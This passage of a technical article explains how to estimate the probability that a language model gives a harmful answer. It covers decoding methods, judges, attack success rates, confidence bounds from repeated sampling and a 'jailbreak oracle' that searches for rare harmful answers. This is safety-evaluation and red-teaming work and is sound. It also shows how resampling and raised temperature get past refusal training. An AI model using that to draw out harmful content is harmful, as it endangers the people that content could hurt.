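# Estimating the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer under a given decoding method

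## How a model's answer becomes a matter of probability

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The user's message and the operator's instructions form the prompt, and the model's continuation is the answer. Developers train the models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with fraud. But a model usually generates its answer through a series of random draws, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) documents prompts that models sometimes refuse and sometimes comply with when only the random seed or the degree of randomness changes.

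Although a model's answers vary, the probability of a harmful one is an exact number once the model, the prompt, the decoding method and the standard for harm are fixed. This number, called the harm probability, may be one in two or one in ten million, and a single answer gives little evidence of which. A tester would expect to see a refusal whether the harm probability was one in a hundred or one in a billion.

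### From scores to an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the prompt and whatever part of the answer already exists, it computes a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

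A language model scores each possible next token, and these scores are converted into positive probabilities that sum to one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, gives the example of a customer-service assistant with four possible next steps. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text. The model computes new scores, and the process repeats until the decoder picks an end token or the answer reaches a length limit.

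The randomness in a model's answer comes from the decoder. With the same weights, text and numerical conditions, the model computes the same scores every time. Even the decoder's draw uses a pseudo-random generator, so a tester who fixes the generator's starting value (its seed) can reproduce an answer exactly. This is useful for debugging, but it shows the tester only one of the possible answers. The harm probability is defined over all the answers the decoder could produce, before a seed is chosen.

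Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, the probability of a complete answer r, made of tokens r₁ to rₙ, is a product:

Pr(r) = P(r₁ given x) × P(r₂ given x, r₁) × … × P(rₙ given x, r₁ … rₙ₋₁)

The response likelihood is the probability that the model gives one particular answer, token for token, to the prompt x. It is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 90 percent, the response likelihood is about 0.00003. Thousands of other wordings may carry the same content, so a low response likelihood is not evidence that answers of that kind are rare.

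### Decoding methods

The simplest decoder is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step:

rₜ = the token i with the largest p_i

No token is drawn at random, so each prompt has one answer. This need not be the most probable answer as a whole, because the most probable token at one step may lead into a stretch where every continuation is unlikely. In practice, the same prompt can still produce different answers. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a server computes several users' requests together in a batch, and that a different batch can change the rounding of the scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this may reverse their order, and the rest of the answer diverges from there.

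Other methods draw at random, after reshaping the distribution. Temperature, written T, divides every score before the softmax:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In terms of the original probabilities, the formula is p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T), which is easier to calculate by hand. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the more likely options, and raising it shifts probability towards the less likely ones. In the customer-service example, T = 0.5 raises the leading option from 0.637 to 0.869 and lowers the least likely from 0.019 to 0.001, while T = 2 lowers the leading option to 0.453 and raises the least likely to 0.079. As T approaches zero, the method approaches greedy decoding, and software that offers a "temperature 0" setting usually switches to greedy decoding.

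Top-k and top-p sampling cut the distribution off. Both choose a set S of permitted tokens, give every other token probability zero, and rescale the remainder:

p̃_i = p_i / Σ_{j in S} p_j for tokens in S, and 0 otherwise

Under top-k, S holds the k most probable tokens. Under top-p, also called nucleus sampling, S is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) to improve the quality of text, not its safety. In their experiments with GPT-2, methods that sought the most probable text fell into loops, and sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish. They attributed the gibberish to the tail, tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together come up too often. A fixed k works poorly because some points in a sentence allow hundreds of sensible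 next words and others only one, whereas the top-p set grows and shrinks accordingly. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) still defines top-p the same way, and notes that people generally choose a temperature by trial and error.

These rules can be combined, typically by applying the temperature first and the cut second. "Decoding method", written D, means the whole combination. Users do not always control it. According to *Claude Fable 5*, the AWS documentation page for a model that Anthropic launched in June 2026, the temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be at least 0.99 or unset, and top-k is not available.

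Unlike cutting, reshaping the probabilities with temperature never reduces any of them to zero, so under temperature sampling alone every possible answer, including every harmful one, has some chance of appearing. Since the model can always give a harmful answer, the useful question is how likely it is to do so.

### Judges, red teams and success rates

A judge, J, decides whether an answer is harmful. It is a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns 1 for harmful and 0 for not harmful. It may be a list of forbidden words, a classifier (often another language model) or a human moderator. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between the judge and the standard it stands in for, such as an expert's reading of a company's usage policy. Judges make mistakes in applying that standard, and those mistakes affect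 any probability computed with J.

Judges come from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points before others do. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. For language models the attack is often a jailbreak, a prompt reworded or extended to get past the model's training to refuse. Red teams usually summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack produced an answer that the judge classified as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues find the name misleading, because the rate measures goals achieved rather than attacks that worked, and a tester can raise it by allowing more tries per goal.

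With one random answer per prompt, each prompt contributes a 1 with probability equal to its own harm probability, so the expected success rate is the average harm probability over the test prompts. If each of 200 prompts has a harm probability of 0.015, the expected success rate is 1.5 percent. It is also 1.5 percent if 3 of the prompts produce harm every time and the other 197 never do. Defending these two models would be very different tasks, but one answer per prompt is not enough to distinguish them.

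Under greedy decoding, the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful answer is either 0 or 1. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes greedy decoding as the dominant set-up in tests of resistance to attack, and criticizes it for ignoring how a deployed model's answers vary.

### The harm probability

The definition now needs only one line. For a model M, a prompt x, a decoding method D and a judge J,

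harm probability = Σ_r Pr(r given M, x, D) × J(x, r)

where the sum runs over every complete answer r. The judge's 1 or 0 works as a switch: the response likelihoods of harmful answers count and all the others drop out. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call this quantity the query-risk. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define it as the probability that the judge returns 1 on a randomly generated answer, which comes to the same thing. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, approach it from the other side and compute the probability that an answer satisfies a requirement, such as containing no private data; the harm probability is one minus that.

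A decision to release a model often needs a yes or a no rather than a number. The question is then whether the harm probability is at least some set level, which has to be chosen because the mathematics does not determine it. Wadhwa and colleagues count a prompt as risky when the probability of an acceptable answer falls below a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 0.99, a prompt is risky when the harm probability exceeds 1 percent.

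The probability of a harmful answer depends on the model, the prompt, the decoding method and the judge, so a model has no single harm probability. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) lists the same four inputs, plus a threshold, for its safety question, although that question concerns the likelihood of a single harmful answer rather than the total probability of all harmful answers. The maximum length of an answer is part of the decoding method, since a cap may end an answer before it turns harmful. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they reply. This reasoning is sampled too, so the sum has to run over all the reasoning that could precede a reply, even if the judge reads only the reply.

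### A worked example

Suppose that, for some harmful request, the first token determines how the model's answer opens. The answer opens as a refusal with probability 0.97, as a compliant answer, A, with probability 0.02, and as a differently worded compliant answer, B, with probability 0.01. A refusal stays harmless to the end. After either compliant opening, the model has two possible continuations, each with probability 0.5. One is harmful because it gives the dangerous details, and the other is harmless because it stays vague.

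At temperature 1, the harmful version of A has a response likelihood of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and the harmful version of B has a response likelihood of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The harm probability is their sum, 0.015. Changing the temperature, or using a top-k of 2 or a top-p of 0.9, affects only the first step, because the two options at the second step stay equally likely under each of these methods.

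| Decoding method | Calculation | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | (0.02 + 0.01) × 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Temperature 0.5 | (0.02² + 0.01²) / (0.97² + 0.02² + 0.01²) × 0.5 = 0.0005 / 0.9414 × 0.5 | about 0.00027 |
| Temperature 2 | (√0.02 + √0.01) / (√0.97 + √0.02 + √0.01) × 0.5 = 0.2414 / 1.2263 × 0.5 | about 0.098 |
| Top-k of 2 | B drops out: 0.02 / (0.97 + 0.02) × 0.5 | about 0.0101 |
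| Top-p of 0.9 | The refusal alone reaches 0.9, so A and B drop out | 0 |
| Greedy | The refusal is the most probable opening | 0 |

The model, the prompt and the judge are the same in every row. The harm probability grows about 370-fold between temperature 0.5 and temperature 2. With a threshold of 1 percent, the prompt fails at temperature 1, narrowly fails with top-k of 2, and passes at temperature 0.5. A tester who used greedy decoding would correctly report that the model always refuses under that method, but the result would not hold for these other settings.

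Combining temperature and top-p can have surprising effects. At temperature 2, the refusal's share shrinks to 0.803. Since that alone no longer reaches 0.9, a top-p of 0.9 now admits A as well. The harm probability becomes 0.1414 / (0.9849 + 0.1414) × 0.5, or about 0.063, whereas the same top-p gave zero at temperature 1. Even the narrow top-p range that Amazon's page allows for Claude Fable 5 would matter in this example. At temperature 1, the harm probability is 0.015 with top-p unset, but setting top-p to 0.99 excludes opening B and lowers the probability by a third, to 0.0101.

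The zeros in the last two rows depend on the numbers chosen, and cautious decoding does not always prevent compliance. Suppose one compliant opening has probability 0.4 and six wordings of a refusal have probability 0.1 each. Sampling at temperature 1 then refuses 60 percent of the time, but greedy decoding always opens with compliance because that opening is the most probable one.

### Three sources of chance

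The draw of the answer is one of three places where chance enters a safety test, and published figures often run them together.

The prompt is also a matter of chance, whether a user sends it or a tester draws it from a list. Angell and colleagues distinguish the distribution of inputs from the distribution of outputs for any one input, and observe that existing evaluations focus mostly on the inputs. Nazeri and colleagues similarly criticize earlier estimates of rare harm, in which the randomness came from the choice of prompt. The probability of harm from a random request can be far from the probability for a particular prompt. The prompt in the worked example leads to harm with probability 0.015, or 15 in a thousand. If one request in a thousand is that prompt and all the others are harmless, a randomly chosen request leads to harm with probability 0.001 × 0.015, or 15 in a million.

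The harm probability is the chance that the answer drawn for a fixed prompt is harmful. The draw is still random when a tester has chosen the prompt and knows exactly what it says.

When the judge is a language model, its verdict may also be random, so it can label the same answer harmful on one run and harmless on the next. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) gives an example with ten answers. Seven are plainly harmful and are always labelled harmful, while three are borderline and are labelled harmful half the time. One run of the judge can therefore report a success rate of 100 percent and another 70 percent for the same ten answers. If the three borderline verdicts are independent, each of these extremes has a one in eight chance on any run, and the average over many runs is 85 percent.

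The definition of the harm probability assumes that the judge J always gives the same answer the same label. If J's labels vary, one can replace the 1 or 0 with the probability of a "harmful" verdict, and the sum still works. But the result then combines two sources of uncertainty that a security team would want to separate. A model that always gives the same borderline answer, which the judge flags half the time, scores 0.5, and so does a model that gives a plainly dangerous answer half the time. Setting the judge's own temperature to zero largely removes the variation in its labels, though they may still be consistently wrong. The tester's choice of judge also matters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8 percent of the variance in ratings on one safety benchmark to differences between judges.

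### Why nobody can add up all the answers

With a fixed judge and access to the model's probabilities, a computer could in principle calculate the harm probability exactly. All possible answers form a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds a token, and each leaf is a complete answer whose response likelihood is the product of the probabilities along its path. The harm probability is the sum of the likelihoods of all the leaves the judge labels harmful. The worked example has five leaves: one refusal and two versions each of A and B.

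A real model's tree of possible answers is too large to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of only 20 tokens, roughly one sentence. Top-k sampling reduces this number drastically, but Lin and colleagues point out that a top-k of 10 still leaves ten choices at each step, and so 10²⁰ paths over the same 20 tokens. A machine that generated and judged a billion answers a second would need more than 3,000 years to get through them, and every further token multiplies the count by ten. Top-p sampling does not even fix the number of branches in advance, because the set of permitted tokens changes from step to step.

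The obstacle is the number of possible answers. A small model has just as large a tree of answers as a large model with the same vocabulary and length limit. Computing the response likelihood of any single answer takes little more than one run of the model over the finished text. It helps somewhat that probability is spread unevenly over the tree. In the worked example, one of the three openings holds 97 percent of it. However, the harmful answers are in the other two branches, which random draws seldom reach.

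## What one sampled answer shows and what thousands show

A tester who cannot add up the probabilities of all the harmful answers can still sample some answers. If the tester sends the same prompt n times, each time in a new conversation and with the same decoding method, each answer is an independent trial with the same unknown probability p of being harmful, called the harm probability. How much the tester can learn from these samples depends on n and p, not on the number of possible answers. Longer answers only take more compute to generate.

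### The chance of seeing any harm

One answer is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

Pr(at least one harmful answer in n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The prompt in the worked example has a harm probability of 0.015 at temperature 1. A tester who samples one answer has a 1.5 percent chance of seeing a harmful one. The chance of seeing at least one rises to 14 percent with 10 answers and 78 percent with 100, and it reaches 95 percent with 199. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for attempts that each succeed with probability 0.01. With 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60 percent, although no single attempt is more effective.

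If each answer has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n samples is close to np when np is far below 1, but not when np is larger. For example, a million answers with a harm probability of one in a million contain one harmful answer on average, but the chance of at least one is only 63 percent, because some batches of a million contain several and 37 percent contain none.

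The formula also requires the answers to be independent. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, point out that a provider could break this condition by caching answers or by changing its servers during the test.

### From a count to an interval

If h of the n answers are harmful, the Monte Carlo estimate of the harm probability p is h/n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For small p, the standard error divided by p is about 1/√(np), so a relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 harmful answers. If p is one in 10,000, that means about a million samples. If no answer is harmful, the estimate and its calculated standard error are both zero, even though a few harmless answers cannot prove that harm is impossible.

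An interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 avoids the problem by working directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count:

Pr(h harmful answers) = C(n, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ

Here C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose which h of the n answers are harmful. The interval consists of the values of p under which the observed count would not be too surprising. Its lower limit l and upper limit u solve

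Σ_{j=h..n} C(n, j) × lʲ × (1 − l)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α/2

Σ_{j=0..h} C(n, j) × uʲ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α/2

With α = 0.05 this is a 95 percent interval, meaning that over many repetitions of the test, at most 5 percent of the intervals miss the true value. If p were above u, a count of h or lower would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time. A tester who needs only an upper limit can use all of α in the second equation, which gives a somewhat lower limit with the same confidence.

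If 10 of 10,000 sampled answers are harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 0.001, and the 95 percent interval is about 0.00048 to 0.0018. A footnote in Angell and colleagues' paper gives the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which must be a misprint for 1.8 × 10⁻³ because it is below the lower end.

When no answer is harmful, the sum for the upper limit has a single term, (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting it equal to α for a one-sided limit gives

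u = 1 − α^(1/n)

| Answers drawn, all harmless | One-sided 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000030 |

After a single refusal, the tester can exclude only harm probabilities above 95 percent. From about 100 answers onwards the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To exclude a harm probability of one in a million, the tester needs

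n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) = 2,995,731

answers, all of them harmless. If one of them turns out harmful, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and a tester who had planned for one harmful answer would have needed about 4.7 million.

Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided form even when the count is zero, so their upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n at 95 percent confidence. Two papers can therefore report different limits for the same data. Nazeri and colleagues also show how the interval changes as answers accumulate, using one prompt and one model at 99 percent confidence. At temperature 0.7 they saw no harmful answers, and the lower limit stayed at zero. At temperature 1.0 they saw four harmful answers, and the limits jumped. A tester should fix n in advance, because stopping when the interval looks good makes the stated confidence level invalid.

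Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, built a set of measures on this kind of sampling. Their "binary leakage bound" is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit, written as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters h + 1 and n − h, a form that most statistics software can compute directly. They also cover judges that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or a no. If F(s) is the share of sampled answers that score s or less, then with confidence 1 − α

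Pr(score above s) ≤ 1 − F(s) + √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

This holds for every threshold s at once, so the tester can choose s after seeing the scores. Scholten and colleagues use the same inequality to derive bounds on the average score and its standard deviation.

The general limit is much weaker for rare harm. If a tester draws 1,024 answers and none scores above s, the general limit at 95 percent confidence is 0.038, compared with 0.0029 for the binary limit. The general limit shrinks only with the square root of n, so getting it down to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion answers. A tester looking for rare harm does better to fix the threshold beforehand and count the answers that exceed it.

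### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues ran such a count on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. They sent the requests to five models without any jailbreak. For each request they drew one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The benchmark's judge, a fine-tuned language model, scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

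| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models by both measures, this is a rise from 1 request to 56. All five are small models with public weights, so the percentages do not apply to the large commercial systems of late 2026.

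The right-hand column counts requests, so a request with one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as a request with 5,000. For a request with exactly one, the 95 percent interval for the harm probability runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Each request that produced no harmful answers could still have a harm probability of up to 3 in 10,000. That limit has 95 percent confidence for each request separately, so across 313 requests, up to 16 of the limits could be wrong on average. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence in all of them together can divide α (here 0.05) by 313, which raises the limit from 3 to almost 9 in 10,000.

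The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. According to Angell and colleagues, a Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but this changed after 1,000 samples per request. They call the model Llama-3.2-8B but evidently mean Llama-3.1-8B, since Llama-3.2-8B is not among the five models. Under greedy decoding, the Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 5 requests.

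Such a reversal can happen without any change in either model. Suppose that model A has a harm probability of 0.1 on 10 prompts out of 100 and zero on the others, while model B has 0.001 on 50 prompts and zero on the others. With ten answers per prompt, a tester should expect harm on 6 or 7 prompts from A and hardly any from B. With 10,000 answers per prompt, the tester should expect harm on 10 prompts from A and 50 from B. A's average harm probability per answer is still 20 times B's, however many answers are sampled. Which model is safer depends on whether the danger comes from ordinary users who ask once or from someone who can ask thousands of times.

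Angell and colleagues' table compares one greedy answer with 10,000 random ones, so both the decoding method and the number of answers differ. Nguyen and colleagues kept the decoding method the same. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model, at temperature 0.8 with top-k and top-p cuts. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found any harm. With 100 answers per request, a judge based on the language model Qwen3 found at least one harmful answer for 25 of the 50 requests. The two results are compatible, because 50 harmless answers rule out only an average harm probability above 5.8 percent. A judge that only searched for typical refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as failures, and some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. When one harmful verdict among 100 or 10,000 answers is enough to count a request as a failure, a judge's rare false alarms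 can produce a large part of the count.

Finding out what a model usually does takes far fewer samples. In *The Instability of Safety*, single answers from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the verdict from many samples 90.3 percent of the time at temperature 1. The paper recommends three samples at low temperatures and more at higher ones, which suits a tester who wants each prompt's typical label. A prompt with a harm probability of 1 percent will nearly always get the label "refuses", which correctly describes its typical answer.

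Angell and colleagues note that many safety evaluations draw one answer per prompt and others draw hundreds. If 300 sampled answers to a prompt are all harmless, the upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer is 1 percent. Lowering that limit to one in a million for each of the 313 requests would take about 940 million answers from each model. Angell and colleagues therefore developed an estimator that needs fewer samples.

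### One answer from each of many prompts

Drawing a single answer per prompt is still the best way to estimate the average harm probability over a large population of prompts, which is a common goal. Suppose a tester can sample at most B answers in total, and draws m prompts at random from the population and s answers to each, so that B = ms. Harm probabilities across the population have mean μ and variance σ².

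The estimate can go wrong through an unlucky choice of prompts or through unlucky answers to them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two parts of the variance, and Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, work them out for yes-or-no outcomes:

Variance of the estimated average = σ²/m + (μ − μ² − σ²)/(ms)

More answers per prompt reduce only the second term. Since m = B/s, the formula becomes

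Variance = [μ(1 − μ) + (s − 1)σ²] / B

Because the budget B is fixed and σ² cannot be negative, the variance is smallest at s = 1, where it equals μ(1 − μ)/B however unevenly the harm is spread over the prompts. Zhou and colleagues reach the same rule for tests of programming ability. The split between the two terms also applies to harmful-answer rates, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows for a test with eight answers to each of 200 prompts.

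How much this choice matters depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. The two models from the first section both average 1.5 percent, but one is equally risky on every prompt and the other is all-or-nothing. With one answer to each of 2,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.27 percentage points for both. With ten answers to each of 200 prompts, it is still 0.27 points for the evenly risky model but 0.86 points for the all-or-nothing one, because the other nine answers to each prompt only repeat the result of the first. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives a general formula: s answers to one prompt are worth s/(1 + (s − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. For the evenly risky model ρ is 0, and for the all-or-nothing one it is 1.

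This result assumes that further prompts cost nothing, and good test prompts are often expensive to write. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of answers per prompt when they are:

s = √( (average of p(1 − p) / σ²) × (cost of a prompt / cost of an answer) )

The result also assumes that the tester wants to generalize to new prompts. If the tester only cares about the prompts on the fixed list, the choice of prompts adds no error, and repeated answers do make the estimate more precise. Confusing these two aims produces wrong error bars. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent typically gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as they should have been for the 99 problems themselves.

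Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* that, for a fixed list of tasks, single answers can give an accurate average without giving the tester a way to know that it is accurate. If the model would respond to each task the same way every time, one run per task yields the exact score, but only repeated runs can reveal this consistency. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend repeating a random part of the list. With a budget of 1,100 runs for 880 coding tasks, they ran every task once and 220 of them a second time. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals on average than choosing 1,100 runs at random from all the planned runs.

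Sampling one answer per prompt can give a good estimate of the average probability of a harmful answer, but it shows almost nothing about any single prompt. Suppose 1,000 prompts produce 15 harmful answers. The 95 percent interval for the average is roughly 0.8 to 2.5 percent, which is precise enough for many decisions. But for each of the 985 prompts with a harmless answer, the upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer is still 0.95.

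The tester also can't conclude that the other 15 prompts, which got harmful answers, are the dangerous ones. One harmful answer in one trial gives a one-sided 95 percent lower limit of 0.05 on a prompt's harm probability. If every prompt actually has a harm probability of 0.015, all 15 of these limits are wrong. This is consistent with the 95 percent guarantee, because 15 errors in 1,000 is well under 5 percent. But the guarantee holds only for prompts chosen before the tester saw the answers, so it doesn't apply to these 15, which were singled out because their answers were harmful. To find out whether they are more dangerous than the rest, the tester has to sample new answers to them.

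### Why a greedy answer is not a sample

Testing one answer per prompt is justified only if that answer is drawn at random using the decoding method that users will get. Greedy decoding is a different method from sampling, so testing more prompts with it makes the estimated rate of harmful answers under greedy decoding more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the rate under sampling.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. In an example with true-or-false questions, a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions, so its average score under sampling is two thirds. Under greedy decoding, it correctly answers every question where that probability exceeds one half, which is three quarters of them. This removes the randomness within each question, but it makes the average score wrong by 8 percentage points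 and increases the variation between questions.

Zhang and colleagues measured such gaps on tests of ability by comparing the score under greedy decoding with the average score over 50 samples at temperature 0.7. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8 percent with greedy decoding and 29.0 percent with sampling. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, it scored 74.5 percent with greedy decoding and 71.1 percent with sampling.

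In safety tests, there is reason to expect that greedy decoding will underestimate harm more often than it overestimates it. If training has made refusal the most probable response to nearly every harmful request, the remaining harmful answers are less probable ones that greedy decoding does not produce. Scholten and colleagues found this pattern on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, with three small models and 1,024 sampled answers per request. The models generally looked robust under greedy decoding, but sampling showed that none of them was. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that evaluations based on one greedy answer overestimate robustness. Repeating the greedy run does not solve this problem. *The Instability of Safety* repeated it five times on 876 harmful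 prompts, and the label changed for 5 to 12 percent of them, depending on the model, but the paper attributes these changes to rounding and inconsistent judging, not to sampling.

Scholten and colleagues also applied their limits to unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. They tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but some sampled answers still contained it, which is direct evidence that the model had not lost it. For 38 percent of the questions, the upper limit on the probability of a correct answer was above 10 percent, so the test could not rule out frequent leaks on those questions.

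## The jailbreak oracle and its likelihood threshold

If a tester can read the model's probabilities, a program can search the tree of possible answers for rare harmful ones instead of waiting for random sampling to produce them. The program can follow branches that the decoder would rarely take and compute the response likelihood of any harmful answer it reaches.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, turned this search into a yes-or-no question. Given a model, a prompt, a decoding method and a judge, is there a harmful answer whose response likelihood reaches a set threshold? They call a procedure that answers this question a jailbreak oracle, and they built a search program, Boa, to approximate one. The version of the paper they presented at the 2026 MLSys conference keeps the definitions but simplifies the program.

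Because the oracle checks answers one at a time, its result can overstate or understate the harm probability by very large factors.

### Why the threshold depends on length

A fixed threshold, such as one in a million, doesn't work because a response's likelihood shrinks with every token, whether the answer is harmful or harmless. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes this shrinkage with a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, calculated as the exponential of the model's average entropy per token. If the branching factor is B, a typical answer of n tokens has a likelihood of about B⁻ⁿ. In the paper's experiments, the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant lowered the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. The largest drop at the start of an answer was from 12 to 1.2.

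Even if a model had only 1.2 plausible tokens per step, a typical answer would have a likelihood of 0.026 after 20 tokens and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ after 200. With a fixed threshold of one in a million, typical answers longer than about 76 tokens would be excluded, and detailed harmful instructions are usually longer than that. A threshold of 10⁻¹⁶ would include typical answers of up to 200 tokens, but also ten-token answers whose tokens have an average probability of only 2.5 percent, which are mostly nonsense.

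Lin and colleagues therefore compare each answer with others of the same length. Their yardstick is the n-token response likelihood:

L_n = the average of Pr(r₁ … rₙ) over answers r of at least n tokens, drawn from the model

The threshold for an answer of n tokens is a fraction of this yardstick:

τ(n) = ε × L_n

The user chooses ε, the likelihood budget. A budget of 10⁻⁴ admits harmful answers down to a ten-thousandth of the average likelihood for their length. The oracle returns Sat (for "satisfiable") if some answer r meets both conditions:

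J(x, r) = 1 and Pr(r) ≥ τ(length of r)

The oracle returns the harmful answer along with the verdict, as a witness. If no such answer exists, it returns Unsat. The conference version adds a third outcome, Timeout, for a search that stops before finishing.

### What the average measures

The formula for L_n uses the model's probabilities twice, once to draw the answers and once as the quantity to average. Let s stand for any opening of n tokens, and q_n for the probability that an answer has at least n tokens. Among answers that long, a share Pr(s)/q_n begins with s. Therefore

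L_n = Σ_s (Pr(s) / q_n) × Pr(s) = (1/q_n) × Σ_s Pr(s)²

When every answer reaches n tokens, q_n is 1 and L_n is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent answers share their first n tokens.

The worked example from the first section has five possible answers: a refusal with likelihood 0.97, two versions of A with 0.01 each, and two versions of B with 0.005 each. If all five have the same length, then

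L = 0.97² + 2 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.005² = 0.941

With a budget of 10⁻⁴, the threshold is 0.000094. The harmful versions of A and B both meet the threshold, so the oracle returns Sat. With a budget of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0094 and only the harmful version of A meets it. With a budget of 1, neither does, so the oracle returns Unsat, even though the harm probability is 0.015 in all three cases.

Squaring gives the most probable answers most of the weight, so the refusal contributes 0.9409 of the 0.9412 in this example. Lin and colleagues describe L_n as capturing typical openings, but an average of probabilities can be far higher than the probability of a typical answer. If one answer has probability 0.1 and every other answer has probability 10⁻²⁰, L_n is 0.01, although nine in ten sampled answers have a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰. When all answers reach n tokens, L_n is at least e^(−H), where H is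 the entropy of the n-token opening, and the two are equal only if all openings are equally likely.

A comparison with typical answers would have some mathematical support. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves that, for a long text generated by a language model, the average log-probability per token is very likely to be close to the average entropy of the distributions the model sampled from. Yang and colleagues confirmed this on answers from a Llama 3 model. But the result concerns averages per token, and a small difference in that average can become a large difference in the likelihood of a whole answer. If two answers of 200 tokens differ by 0.05 in average log-probability, their likelihoods differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is more than the factor of 10,000 that a budget of 10⁻⁴ allows.

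The budget also covers the whole answer, however long it is. Spread evenly over 20 tokens, a budget of 10⁻⁴ lets each token be 37 percent less probable than average, but over 200 tokens the margin falls to 4.5 percent per token. If a long harmful answer uses up the budget in an unlikely opening, the rest of its tokens must be at least as probable as average overall.

### One likely answer or many unlikely ones

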